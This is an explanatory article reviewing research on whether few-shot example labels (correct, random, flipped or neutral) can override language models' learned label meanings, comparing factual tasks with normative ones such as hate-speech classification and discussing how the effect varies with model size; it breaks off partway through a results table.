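# Can few-shot examples override a language model's semantic priors on normative tasks as well as factual ones?

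## What is a semantic prior, and when do examples override it?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A user can set it a task by writing a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one. For instance, someone who wants to sort online comments into "hateful" and "not hateful" can paste in four labelled comments, add a fifth without a label, and take the model's next words as its answer. Giving the model a handful of examples in this way is called few-shot prompting. The model's use of those examples, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets), is called in-context learning.

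A model's semantic prior is the link between inputs and label words that it learned in training, before seeing any examples in the prompt. Its training text contained the word "hateful" in many settings, so it would label the fifth comment fairly well with no examples. Researchers can't observe the prior directly, so they approximate it with the zero-shot prediction, the model's answer when the prompt contains instructions but no examples. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, define "pre-training preference" this way. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, treats the zero-shot model as a classifier and compares its predictions with the answers the model gives after seeing examples.

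A low zero-shot score is poor evidence of a weak prior. Krishna Kumar tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, could identify duplicate questions. Its zero-shot accuracy was 40.6%. Eight correctly labelled examples raised that to 78.4%, but eight examples with every label reversed also raised it, to 71.6%. The reversed labels can hardly have taught the model the right mapping. More likely, the examples showed it what kind of task this was, and it then used knowledge that the instruction alone had failed to bring out.

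### One prompt, four sets of labels

Normally the examples and the prior agree, so you can't tell from a right answer which of them produced it. Experimenters separate their effects by changing the labels but not the inputs. A prompt might ask "Is this comment hateful?", give four labelled comments, and end with "Immigrants are parasites" for the model to label.

| Comment | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Neutral labels |
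|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Those people are vermin. Throw them out." | hateful | hateful | not hateful | foo |
| "The new bus timetable is a mess." | not hateful | hateful | hateful | bar |
| "Women are too stupid to vote." | hateful | not hateful | not hateful | foo |
| "Well played, both teams." | not hateful | not hateful | hateful | bar |
| "Immigrants are parasites." (the answer that follows the examples) | hateful | no pattern to follow | not hateful | foo |

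The correct version is the baseline. It measures how well the model does when prior and examples point the same way.

Random labels are assigned by coin toss, so they carry no information about the comments. The examples still show that the inputs are comments and that the possible answers are "hateful" and "not hateful". If a model does well anyway, it has recognised a familiar task and applied its prior. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) used random labels to test whether models need correct example labels.

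Flipped labels carry as much information as correct ones, but that information contradicts the prior, so they directly test whether the examples or the prior determines the model's answer. They are easy to confuse with random labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes the two by the answer the experimenter hopes for, which is the original label after random examples and the new label after flipped ones.

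Neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar" have no meaning related to the task, so the model must learn the mapping from the example pairs. Completely neutral labels are hard to find. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that even "0" is biased towards "negative", so they randomly re-paired symbols and classes for each prompt to cancel the bias. The prompt must also leave out the opening question, since "Is this comment hateful?" reveals the task.

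A model might fail to follow flipped labels because it cannot learn a mapping from examples, or because the words' familiar meanings interfere. Comparing flipped with neutral labels helps distinguish these causes. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested both and found that models almost always followed neutral labels better. On film reviews, one mid-sized model, text-curie-001, did 74 percentage points better with neutral labels. It could learn the mapping well when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but could not use "positive" for a bad review.

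Studies of "flipped labels" sometimes run different tests. Krishna Kumar kept an instruction above the flipped examples to classify each review as positive or negative, while Wei and colleagues used only a template of inputs and outputs. The instruction also pulls the model towards its prior, so one would expect fewer flips with it than without it, even in the same model.

### Unmoved, neutralised, overridden

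Suppose a model classifies 90% of comments correctly when given correctly labeled examples, on a test set where half the comments are hateful. We then flip every example label but still score the answers against the original labels.

- If accuracy stays near 90%, the examples have left the prior unmoved.
- If it falls to about 50%, the examples have neutralised the prior.
- If it falls well below 50%, the examples have overridden the prior. A complete flip would give 10%, because the model would also invert its own mistakes.

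Wei and colleagues observed both kinds of fall. Their GPT-3 models fell only to guessing level, while text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% on average, and they attributed the difference to model size. Wei and Zhou (2023), in a blog post with the same title, report roughly the same fall for a different model, code-davinci-002. Some other groups, including Kossen and colleagues, score against the flipped labels instead, so a complete flip by the model above would score 90% rather than 10%.

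A fall to 50% accuracy does not show that the examples have overridden the prior, because very different behaviours can produce that number. The model may be guessing, answering "hateful" every time, or following the examples on half the comments and its prior on the other half. In each case the flipped labels have changed the model's answers, but the model has not adopted the new mapping, so a user who wanted that mapping would get the wrong answer half the time.

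Krishna Kumar found that after eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on film reviews, down from 90.4% with no examples, and 53.7% on ETHOS, a collection of comments labelled for hate speech. Both results show a neutralised prior. The paper's headline claim is stronger, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ, so even a model that flipped every answer would score zero. The override rate therefore adds no evidence beyond the accuracies.

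Low accuracy is even weaker evidence when a task has more than two labels. On a news-topic task with four labels, the same model's answers matched the original label 43.9% of the time, the flipped label 20.8% of the time, and neither about a third of the time.

The model's zero-shot accuracy on ETHOS, a hate speech dataset, was only 66.4%, so even if it ignored the examples, it would agree with the flipped labels on about a third of the comments. Agreement with flipped labels therefore needs to be compared with zero-shot accuracy to show whether the examples had an effect.

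The discussion so far concerns only the answers a model gives. Kossen and colleagues set a stricter test by also measuring how much probability the model put on each label. With flipped examples, their large models beat guessing on the new mapping but stayed less certain than with correct examples, and the gap levelled off as examples were added. They therefore conclude that examples cannot fully overcome the prior. By the definition above, the examples did override it, at least where accuracy rose well past chance. Both conclusions can hold because a prior can stop determining the model's answer and still lower its confidence.

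### Three senses of "normative"

Labelling a comment as hateful seems to be a different kind of task from labelling a news story as sport. The first is usually called "normative", but people use that word for at least three things, which can occur separately.

Some label words, such as "hateful", both describe a comment and condemn it. Philosophers call such words thick. *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark about choosing the right action in scenes filmed from a first-person view, tries to keep thick words out of its facts. Its annotators had to avoid words like "rude" or "irresponsible" wherever they could state the same information as something visible in the scene. Replacing "hateful" with "foo" in a prompt also removes the thick word, but it doesn't specify which comments count as "foo".

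That is a question about the standard, which people may reasonably dispute. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) write in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that there is "no single objective truth" about hate speech. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The group that went by personal feeling reached 0.20, the group given only a short definition reached 0.15, and the group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what should count as hate speech, and detailed guidelines reduced it. Many definitions are available. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 from research papers, platform policies, official documents and chatbots. They broke these down into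 14 elements that a definition may include or leave out, such as a list of protected traits or a clause on implicit hate.

Whether a task is normative in this sense depends more on the question than on the text. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked some people whether a picture or comment had certain features (is this dog large?) and others whether it broke a rule against those same features. The second group found fewer violations than the first group's answers implied, though the two should logically have matched. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments and 15 to 20 for school meals and pets.

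The remaining sense of a prior is a view that the model's developers may have trained it to hold, on purpose or not. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on questions such as whether to stop immigration during the training that follows pretraining. Fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on one set of conversations raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, while fine-tuning it on another left that probability almost unchanged and moved the model towards supporting immigration. Later tuning on human preferences usually changed little. The study measured free-form answers, so it shows that tuning can install a view, but not how well such a view would withstand contrary examples.

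A semantic prior need not come from pretraining text alone. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made their models less likely to follow flipped labels. Tuning can also have the opposite effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored some of the lost ability. The sources of a prior are hard to separate in a finished model. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied nine models' concepts of toxicity and could not tell which stage of training had fixed them, because all nine had already gone through instruction tuning.

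The table below roughly groups the tasks in this literature. Entailment tasks involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Moral foundations tasks involve identifying which broad kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, a text appeals to. The last column is the most speculative, since developers publish little about what they train for.

| Task | Evaluative label word? | Disputed standard? | View trained into the model? |
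|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | No | Rarely | Unlikely |
| Entailment | No | In borderline cases | Unlikely |
| Sentiment | Yes, mildly | In borderline cases | Unlikely |
| Emotion | Partly | Readers disagree, but mostly about what the writer feels | Unlikely |
| Moral foundations | Yes | Yes | Plausible |
| Hate speech | Strongly | Yes | Likely |

Labelling emotion is not clearly a normative task, because two readers can disagree over whether a message is angry or sad without disagreeing about any value. Low agreement among annotators therefore does not by itself make a task normative. Moral judgement is more clearly normative. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) presents a dataset of judgements on whether an action suits its setting. The researchers collected five people's views of each situation because they considered such judgements subjective.

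Most studies also use sentiment as the factual case, even though its labels, "positive" and "negative", are words of approval and disapproval. Röttger and colleagues list sentiment among the subjective tasks. Test sets can hide this subjectivity. For financial sentiment, Wei and colleagues used only the sentences on which all the annotators had agreed, which removed the disputed cases. Comparing hate speech with sentiment therefore means comparing a strongly evaluative label whose standard is disputed with a mildly evaluative label whose standard is mostly settled. Topic and entailment are cleaner controls.

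### Flipping a meaning and moving a boundary

If *y*(*x*) is the original label of comment *x*, the flipped label is φ(*y*(*x*)), where φ changes "hateful" to "not hateful" and vice versa. Every label changes, but the comments are still divided into the same two groups.

In content moderation, people who steer a grader (a model that scores or labels text by a standard its user sets) usually want to widen or narrow the category "hateful" without changing its core meaning. For example, they may want it to include insults about body weight or exclude attacks on politicians. The new label *y*′(*x*) then equals *y*(*x*) for most comments and differs only near the boundary. The comments that matter are the contested items, where the model's zero-shot prediction disagrees with the user's standard.

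A boundary shift is milder than flipping the labels in one respect, since no example has to contradict the ordinary meaning of the word, but the prompt contains much less evidence of it. Every flipped example of a clear case counts against the prior. If one comment in ten is contested, however, four examples picked at random will include no contested comment about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the model then has nothing from which to infer the new boundary. A model could follow flipped labels faithfully and still miss a boundary shift, or follow a boundary shift but not flipped labels, so results on one do not carry over to the other.

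Most experiments that alter example labels flip them. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) does the same with written rules by reassigning definitions among the labels. Evidence on boundaries comes mainly from studies that keep the label word and change the written standard. When Casanova and colleagues used a narrow definition that required an attack on someone's identity, their models flagged too few comments by 7 to 12 percentage points, measured against the datasets' own labels. Broad definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. The wording therefore changed the models' overall strictness, but a shift in the total does not show that the right comments changed labels.

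*LPG* (2026) does examine individual verdicts. The researchers took texts that broke a written policy and deleted only the rule each text had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically to apply such policies, did so in only 36%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images. Several models could identify risky content but did not consistently change their verdict when a different policy applied to the same image.

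## Do models learn from example labels or only recognise the task?

Flipping the labels in a prompt is a useful experiment only if the model's output depends on which label goes with which input. In 2022, an experiment with random labels seemed to show that this pairing hardly mattered. Several later studies worked out how widely that result applied.

### The random-label experiment

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Sewon Min and colleagues tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and ten for multiple choice, but ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets because of limited resources. Each prompt contained either no examples, 16 correctly labelled examples, or 16 examples with labels picked at random from the possible answers.

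Correct examples usually beat no examples, but random labels, surprisingly, did nearly as well. They lowered scores by 0 to 5 points depending on the model, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Making every label wrong often lowered scores only a little more. MetaICL, a small model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of its gain on classification. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, was more sensitive and lost nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no examples.

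To find what besides the pairing of inputs and labels could explain the gain, the researchers altered the other parts of the examples one at a time. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. With only inputs or only labels, the models performed about as badly as with no examples. On this account, the examples show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the text is laid out, and the model uses its prior to choose the answer. Krishna Kumar's duplicate-question result, where reversed labels also raised accuracy, is consistent with this account.

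Min and colleagues wrote that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means picking up the input–label mapping in the prompt. They added that models do learn in a looser sense, which includes adapting to the format and the range of answers. They also drew a testable implication that in-context learning may fail on a task whose mapping the model did not already have from pretraining.

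### What the average hid

Three months later, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) objected in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that average performance over many datasets can change little even when performance on individual datasets changes a lot. They had found cases where labels mattered greatly, and they proposed two ways to measure how much.

The first, which they call sensitivity, is the slope of a straight line. They gave a model examples with varying shares of correct labels, *s*, and fitted

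accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × *s*.

A slope β₁ of 0 means the model does equally well whatever the labels are, and a slope of 1 means accuracy falls one point for every point of label correctness lost. The average slope across 17 classification datasets was about 0.31 in the study's own set-up. Random labels on a two-label task are wrong about half the time, so this slope implies a loss of roughly 15 points of accuracy, several times what the 2022 averages suggested.

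Their other measure compares the harm done by random labels with the whole benefit of having examples:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples).

Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 70% with random labels and 80% with correct ones. The ratio is 10/30, so a third of the benefit came from the labels being right. This effect could escape notice when a model does very badly with no examples, because the gain from adding randomly labelled examples is so large that the further gain from correct labels looks trivial on a chart, even if it is 10 points.

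Slopes varied a lot between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a collection of hate speech. Some of this effect comes from label frequency rather than the mapping from inputs to labels. In a dataset where one label is much more common than the other, corrupting the labels also changes how often each appears, and that alone can affect a model's answers. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in the examples for such datasets, the average slope fell but remained positive, at 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 0.31 for GPT-J.

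The effect of wrong labels also depended on the set-up. Min's team ran each model with a "direct" method, which picks the most probable label given the input, and a "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method and longer task descriptions in the prompt made models less sensitive to wrong labels, while more examples made them more sensitive. Half of the twelve model-and-method combinations in Min's 2022 experiment used the channel method, so its averages were weighted towards the conditions in which labels matter least.

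### Looking at probabilities instead of answers

Accuracy depends only on which label the model finds most probable. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 95% after correctly labelled examples and 60% after randomly labelled ones, its answer and its accuracy stay the same. Kossen and colleagues therefore repeated the random-label experiment and measured log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. They measured it at every number of examples, from none up to as many as the prompt could hold, using the open LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks.

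The table gives the loss in log likelihood, for some of those tasks, when random labels replaced correct ones in the longest prompts. A loss of 0.51 means the geometric mean probability of the right label fell to about 60% of its value with correct labels. A loss of 0.80 means it fell to about 45%, and a loss of 0.03 means it barely changed.

| Task | LLaMa-2 7B | LLaMa-2 70B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B |
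|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| News topic | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Whether two medical questions match | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Entailment | 0.03 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The smaller models struggled to beat guessing on the tasks with near-zero entries in the last two rows, even with correct labels. Random labels could therefore hardly lower their accuracy, so those entries offer little support for the 2022 result. Wherever a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always hurt its performance, and they hurt LLaMa-2 70B on all nine tasks. The damage grew as the prompts got longer.

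Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier experiment missed this:

1. It measured only which answer the model gave, not the probabilities behind it.
2. It used 16 examples, and the effect of random labels grows with the number of examples.
3. Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more.
4. On some tasks its models may have been close to guessing, where labels have little left to affect.

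The second reason needs some defending, because Min's team varied the number of examples and found a gap of only 0.8 to 1.6 points almost throughout. But for classification they did this with MetaICL, the model that random labels affected least (it never lost more than 0.9 points in the main experiment), so the check could hardly have revealed an effect that grows with the number of examples in other models. Both earlier papers support the fourth reason. Min's team noted that several of their models, when run with the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many datasets, and Yoo and colleagues found that the tasks with the flattest slopes were the ones their models could barely do.

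The evidence on model size is less consistent. Yoo and colleagues tested five models up to GPT-3 and found that sensitivity to wrong labels levelled off at about 6 billion parameters. However, they measured accuracy and compared models from different families, whereas Kossen and colleagues compared small and large models from the same family.

Random labels can also greatly reduce plain accuracy. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested three open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on a very easy task, deciding whether a short description fitted a dog, a cat, a bird or a fish. The models were right 78% to 92% of the time with eight correctly labelled examples, but only 45% to 73% of the time with random labels. Guessing would give 25%, so the models still recognised the task with random labels.

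None of this shows that a model can learn a new mapping. Given a prompt full of mislabelled film reviews, a model that could already classify them correctly might treat the labels as unreliable and become less confident about the next one. The pairing of reviews with labels would then make a difference without the model having to learn anything new.

### A mapping the models could not have known

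To test whether models can learn a task from examples rather than only recognise it, Kossen and colleagues needed a task whose answers were certain to be missing from the training data. They used private messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, and the model had to identify which of the two wrote each message. They took the last 151 messages and removed 42 that were just links, meeting notes and the like, which left 58 by one author and 51 by the other.

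The messages are ordinary, such as a question about whether 10.30 on Tuesday would work, or a reply of "No problem!" A model may well know what identifying an author involves, but it can't know how these two people write. The messages also contain few clues, since half of them are under about 70 characters. Always naming the more frequent writer would be right 53% of the time.

All the LLaMa-2 models did better than chance, their accuracy rose as they saw more examples, and the larger ones did best. Of all the models tested, only the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Falcon failed. These results are the clearest evidence against the prediction that in-context learning cannot work without a mapping from pretraining. They come from one small dataset with one pair of writers, so they show little about how well models learn new mappings in general. Unlike with flipped labels, the examples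 also had no prior to overcome, because nothing in the models' training favoured one author over the other for any message.

### Separating recognition from learning

The two sides now look less opposed. A model keeps much of its ability when the examples have random labels, so it must be recognising tasks it already knows. The Slack experiment shows that it can also learn a mapping from the examples. Pan and colleagues call these abilities task recognition and task learning, and set out to measure each separately.

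They define task recognition by what it ignores. Write the examples as inputs *x*₁ … *x*ₖ with labels *y*₁ … *y*ₖ. If a model is only recognising the task, its prediction for a new input *x* depends on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, but not on which belongs to which:

*p*(*y* | *x*, the pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)) = *p*(*y* | *x*, all the *x*ᵢ, all the *y*ᵢ).

A model that only recognises the task would give the same answers if you shuffled the labels among the examples, because it uses the examples to identify the task and then answers from its prior. Task learning is whatever a model learns from how the inputs and labels are paired.

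Ordinary prompts with correct labels let a model both recognise the task and learn from the labels, so Pan and colleagues added a condition with random labels to isolate recognition and one with neutral labels, mainly numbers, to isolate learning. They ran all three conditions on 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and entailment or paraphrase, with up to 32 examples in the prompt. The models were GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT, a family of open models (350 million to 66 billion).

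With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above guessing after eight examples, and a model 500 times its size did not do much better. With neutral labels, small models did badly however many examples they saw, while large models improved steadily as examples were added. With 32 examples, the largest models scored well above their random-label results. With only 16, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with correct labels, though LLaMA 65B did not.

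This explains much of the earlier disagreement. With small models and eight examples, Pan and colleagues also found that correct and random labels gave almost the same accuracy. With larger models and more examples, accuracy improved with correct labels but not with random ones. Most of the 2022 experiments used models with 13 billion weights or fewer, and models of that size rely mostly on recognising the task.

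The flat line for random labels, however, isn't strong evidence that recognition stops improving with size. Random-label accuracy measures pure recognition only if the model ignores the pairs, and the log likelihoods above show that large models don't. A larger model might be better at recognising the task but also more distracted by the noise, and the two effects could cancel out. The rise with neutral labels doesn't have this problem, since noise can't produce it.

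Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) later looked for signs that the two abilities are separate. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, they applied the same three conditions to copies of models saved at intervals during pretraining. Often one ability had improved since the previous copy while the other had got worse, and for some models this happened in more than half of the intervals. They describe the two abilities as competing. That may be too strong, because two unrelated scores that fluctuate would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Still, two measures of a single ability should mostly rise and fall together, and these did not.

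Interfering with a model's parts gives more direct evidence. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They identified the heads that most strongly favoured the task's label words as a group, and those that most strongly favoured the correct label over the wrong ones. Disabling the top 3% of the first kind cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the same number of the second kind lowered that share by only about 10% but accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually gave a valid label but chose the correct one less often.

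"Recognition" here means only identifying which words are possible answers, whereas Pan and colleagues also include applying a prior to choose between them. This narrower ability alone can have drastic effects. When Liu labelled all eight examples "cat", the three models got every description of a dog wrong. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, four models gave the word "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put much of the remaining probability on the nonsense words. Models seem to treat the labels they have seen as a nearly complete list of the possible answers. A new label word in the output is therefore weak evidence of task learning, because the model may have picked up the labels without learning which inputs they go with.

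Pan and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about their own distinction. A model that succeeds with neutral labels may be matching the pattern in the examples to a concept it already has, rather than learning a new mapping from scratch. They say one could regard this as "an advanced form of" task recognition. For example, if film reviews are labelled 0 and 1, the reviews alone suggest that the task is probably sentiment. Once the model has inferred that, it only has to learn which number means praise, and a single clear example would settle it. This is much less learning than working out from scratch what separates positive reviews from negative ones.

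The same could be true of the Slack messages. The pairing of style with author was new, but the models may already have been able to detect the features that distinguished the authors, perhaps punctuation or a habit of asking questions. If so, examples work well for attaching new labels to distinctions a model can already draw, but these experiments did not test whether examples can also teach it a new distinction.

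## Does the ability to override grow with model size?

Randomizing example labels affects larger models more than small ones, which suggests that larger models rely more on the pairing between inputs and labels. If so, they should also be better at adopting labels that contradict their prior. But a larger model has usually learned the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" more thoroughly, which should make its prior harder to override. Wei and colleagues compared models of very different sizes to see which effect is stronger.

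### From GPT-3 to PaLM

The experiments covered five model families. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in four sizes, from about 350 million to 175 billion weights. Two later OpenAI families were InstructGPT, which was trained further to follow instructions, and Codex, which was trained further on computer code. Google's PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM consists of the same three models after instruction tuning.

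The flipped-label experiment covered six tasks with two labels each: film-review sentiment, financial sentiment, subjective versus objective sentences, duplicate questions, entailment and hate speech. Each dataset had 100 test items, and the prompt for each item contained a new set of examples, 16 per label. The researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels, from none to all, and scored the answers against the original labels. With half flipped, the labels are effectively random, and beyond that most examples follow the reversed mapping.

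Wei and colleagues concluded that overriding a prior is an "emergent" ability, meaning one that appears only once models are large enough. Text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, clearly overrode its priors, with accuracy falling from 90.3% to 22.5%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to guessing level, and small models in the other families often stayed above it. Flan-PaLM did not fall below guessing level at any size.

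Only the comparison among PaLM models isolates the effect of size, because those models share the same training data and procedure. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers had to assume how they ranked by size. Text-davinci-002 may also differ from the weaker models in its family in training as well as size.

The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, also fits the conclusion poorly. It has 175 billion weights, nearly three times as many as the middle PaLM model, but it did not override its prior. Wei and colleagues counted it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the claim that only large models override their priors partly true by definition. Results in their appendix suggest a better explanation. Even with correct labels, davinci did no better than chance on duplicate questions and entailment, and a model that can't do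 a task has no answers to reverse. How well a model does the task may matter more than its number of weights, although the two usually rise together.

### How far did the models move?

Drops in accuracy are hard to compare across models because they depend on each model's accuracy with correct labels. A model that scores 70% with correct labels would lose 40 points if it reversed every answer, while one that scores 95% would lose 90.

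To put models on one scale, let *a* be a model's accuracy with correct example labels, and *f* its accuracy against the original labels when every example label is flipped. Suppose the model follows the flipped mapping with probability *w* and the familiar mapping otherwise. When it follows the familiar mapping, it is right with probability *a*. When it follows the flipped one, it reverses its usual answer, so it is right only where it would normally have been wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*. Therefore

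*f* = (1 − *w*)*a* + *w*(1 − *a*) = *a* − *w*(2*a* − 1),

and so

*w* = (*a* − *f*) / (2*a* − 1).

The flip share, *w*, is 0 if the flipped labels change nothing and 1 if the model reverses every answer. For text-davinci-002, it is (0.903 − 0.225) / 0.806, or about 0.84. PaLM's lowest accuracy is 31%, so its flip share is at least 0.69, because *w* can't be smaller than 1 − *f* when the accuracy *f* is below one half.

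A model that guesses at random gets a flip share of 0.5, whatever the value of *a*, and so does a model that always gives the same answer on a balanced test. Only values well above 0.5 therefore count as an override.

The measure also becomes unreliable when a model can barely do the task, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In Krishna Kumar's experiments, for example, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 42.9% on a paraphrase dataset with correct labels and 34.8% with flipped ones, for which the formula gives a meaningless −0.57. The formula also assumes that every answer is one of the two labels, but small models sometimes reply with something else, such as an answer to a question they were supposed to label.

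The average flip share of 0.84 could also hide large differences between tasks, since five datasets with a complete flip and one with no movement would give almost the same number. With only 100 test items, chance alone could move the flip share for a single dataset by about 0.1 in either direction.

### Learning new labels comes before reversing old ones

When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. The largest Codex model, code-davinci-002, still averaged 84.2% across six prompt formats, ranging from 77.9% to 87.7%. Numbers, letters and fruit names generally worked about as well as labels as "foo" and "bar" did.

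The effect of size depended heavily on the task. On entailment, with eight examples per label, the two smaller PaLM models performed at chance and only the 540-billion-parameter one did well. Two smaller Codex models also performed at chance, while code-davinci-002 scored over 80%. But learning neutral labels for positive and negative film reviews didn't require a very large model. The smallest InstructGPT model reached 80%, and the mid-sized text-curie-001 reached 94%.

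Flipped labels are harder to learn than neutral ones. text-curie-001 did 74 points worse with flipped labels, so it must have matched them only about 20% of the time. The gap was smaller for small models, which often couldn't learn either mapping, and for the largest, which could learn both fairly well.

To test how much the models relied on the meaning of the inputs, the researchers replaced input words with other words from the same prompt. When they replaced every word, even code-davinci-002 and PaLM-540B did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. This reliance on meaning fits the idea that the examples mostly attach new names to distinctions the models had already learned.

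A separate experiment used inputs with no familiar meaning. Each input was a list of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, labelled by a hidden rule that multiplied each number by a fixed weight, added the results and compared the total with a threshold. The model saw 32 labelled lists and had to say which side of the threshold a new list fell on. With 16 numbers per list, code-davinci-002 beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller Codex models beat it by no more than 9. So examples can teach at least some new distinctions. It isn't clear that size explains the gap between the Codex models, though, because the three PaLM models did about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers, the longest the researchers tried with them.

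### Do small models ignore flipped labels?

Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of the 2023 conclusion. They found that small models change their predictions after seeing flipped examples, and they argue that large models don't fully override their priors. They tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the flipped labels often rose significantly above guessing, including in some of the smaller models.

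Part of the disagreement comes from the words "small" and "ignore". Wei's team wrote that small models ignore flipped labels, but the accuracy of their GPT-3 models fell to chance, so those models had clearly reacted to the labels. The smallest models in Kossen's later study are about the size of GPT-3's second largest, so we can't tell from it how a model with 350 million weights behaves. The prompts also differed, since Kossen's team added examples until the prompt was full and Wei's team stopped at 32.

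The objection about large models is based on their confidence. The researchers measured the entropy of each prediction, or how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible labels. With two labels, entropy ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to 0.69, when it gives both labels equal probability. With four labels, the maximum is 1.39. The table shows how much higher entropy was with flipped labels than with correct ones in the longest prompts.

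| Task | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Subjective or objective | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| News topic (four labels) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

If larger models were better at overriding their priors, these gaps should shrink as models grow. The gap for film reviews does shrink in the LLaMA-2 family, from three quarters of the possible range to one quarter, but in most other comparisons the larger model has an equal or bigger gap. This does not prove that priors are harder to override in larger models, because larger models also tend to be more certain when the labels are correct, which leaves more room for their certainty to fall.

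Kossen and colleagues inferred that further examples would not remove the gap, mainly because it levelled off before the prompt was full. They could not test this directly because these models accept only a limited amount of text. The result is therefore good evidence that the gap persists within those prompts, but weaker evidence that it is permanent.

The two studies support each other on other points. Kossen's models learned correct labels fastest, then arbitrary letters such as "A" and "B", and flipped labels slowest, as one would expect from the earlier experiment. Classifying sentences as subjective or objective stands out in both studies. It was the task on which even Wei's smallest models moved towards the flipped labels, and it had the smallest entropy gap in every LLaMA-2 model. Models may have only a weak prior about what "subjective" means as a label, but neither group tested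 that explanation.

### Eight examples in small open models

Krishna Kumar makes a much stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that small models "cannot flip their labels". The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using one, two, four or eight examples in total. The override rate is zero by definition, so the accuracies are the useful evidence. The table shows the accuracies for short film reviews with eight examples and the flip share they imply.

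| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Flip share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (instruction-tuned) | 84.2% | 66.9% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 90.7% | 81.6% | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 37.4% | 0.65 |
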